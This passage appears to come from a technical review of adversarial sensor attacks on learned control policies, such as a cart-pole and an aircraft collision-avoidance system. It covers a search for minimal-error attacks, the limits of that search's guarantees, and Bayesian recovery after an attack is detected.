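By the time the search finds a path, it has already explored every path that needs less error, so the path it finds needs the least error, up to the tolerance of the binary search. If the search stops early, the error level it reached is still a lower bound on the error needed for that starting state and run length.

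On a cart-pole, the smallest successful attack found by the search changed the sensor readings by 1.6 per cent of their range. The best of three earlier attack methods first succeeded at 1.65 per cent, while the other two needed more than 13 per cent. The search can also show which sensor most needs protection. In an aircraft collision-avoidance system, an error of about 5 degrees in one angle was enough to cause a collision, but when that angle was exact, the system tolerated much larger errors in its other inputs.

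The guarantee covers one starting state and a limited number of steps. Krish and colleagues capped the cart-pole runs at 15 steps because the number of paths can double with each step. The resonance in Wang and colleagues' cart-pole builds over hundreds of steps, so a search this short would miss it. The result also does not transfer directly to policies with continuous actions. When Krish and colleagues replayed the errors found for a simplified aircraft controller on the original continuous one, no trial ended in a collision.

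### Recovery after detection

After an alarm, the controller has to determine which sensors are still reliable. In *Active Bayesian Inference*, it combines the alarms with information about which sensors contribute to which part of the state estimate to compute the probability that each sensor is under attack. It then disables the suspicious sensors and recomputes the recent estimates without them.

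If the alarms leave doubt about a sensor, the controller can choose an action that tests it. It computes one state estimate with the sensor and one without it, then picks the safe action for which the two estimates predict the most different next readings. The next reading shows which estimate was right. This works only in a plant where the effect of an action depends on the state, because otherwise any action shifts both predictions equally.

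In simulations of the longer attacks on the cart-pole, which had a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial sensor, the pole fell every time with all the comparison methods and much less often with the new method. One comparison method ignored all sensors after an alarm and relied on the model's predictions. It failed even though it received a signal when the attack ended, because its predictions had drifted by then.

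These simulations do not prove that the loop is safe during recovery. Each set of remaining sensors creates a different loop, so with three sensors the designer may have to certify up to seven loops. The designer must also include the estimator's memory in the plant model and count each test action as an extra disturbance. The state at the switch becomes the new loop's initial state and uses up part of its region of validity. For the unstable plant with the limited motor, a false reading of −6 leaves fewer than ten steps to detect the attack and switch before the motor can no longer bring the state back.
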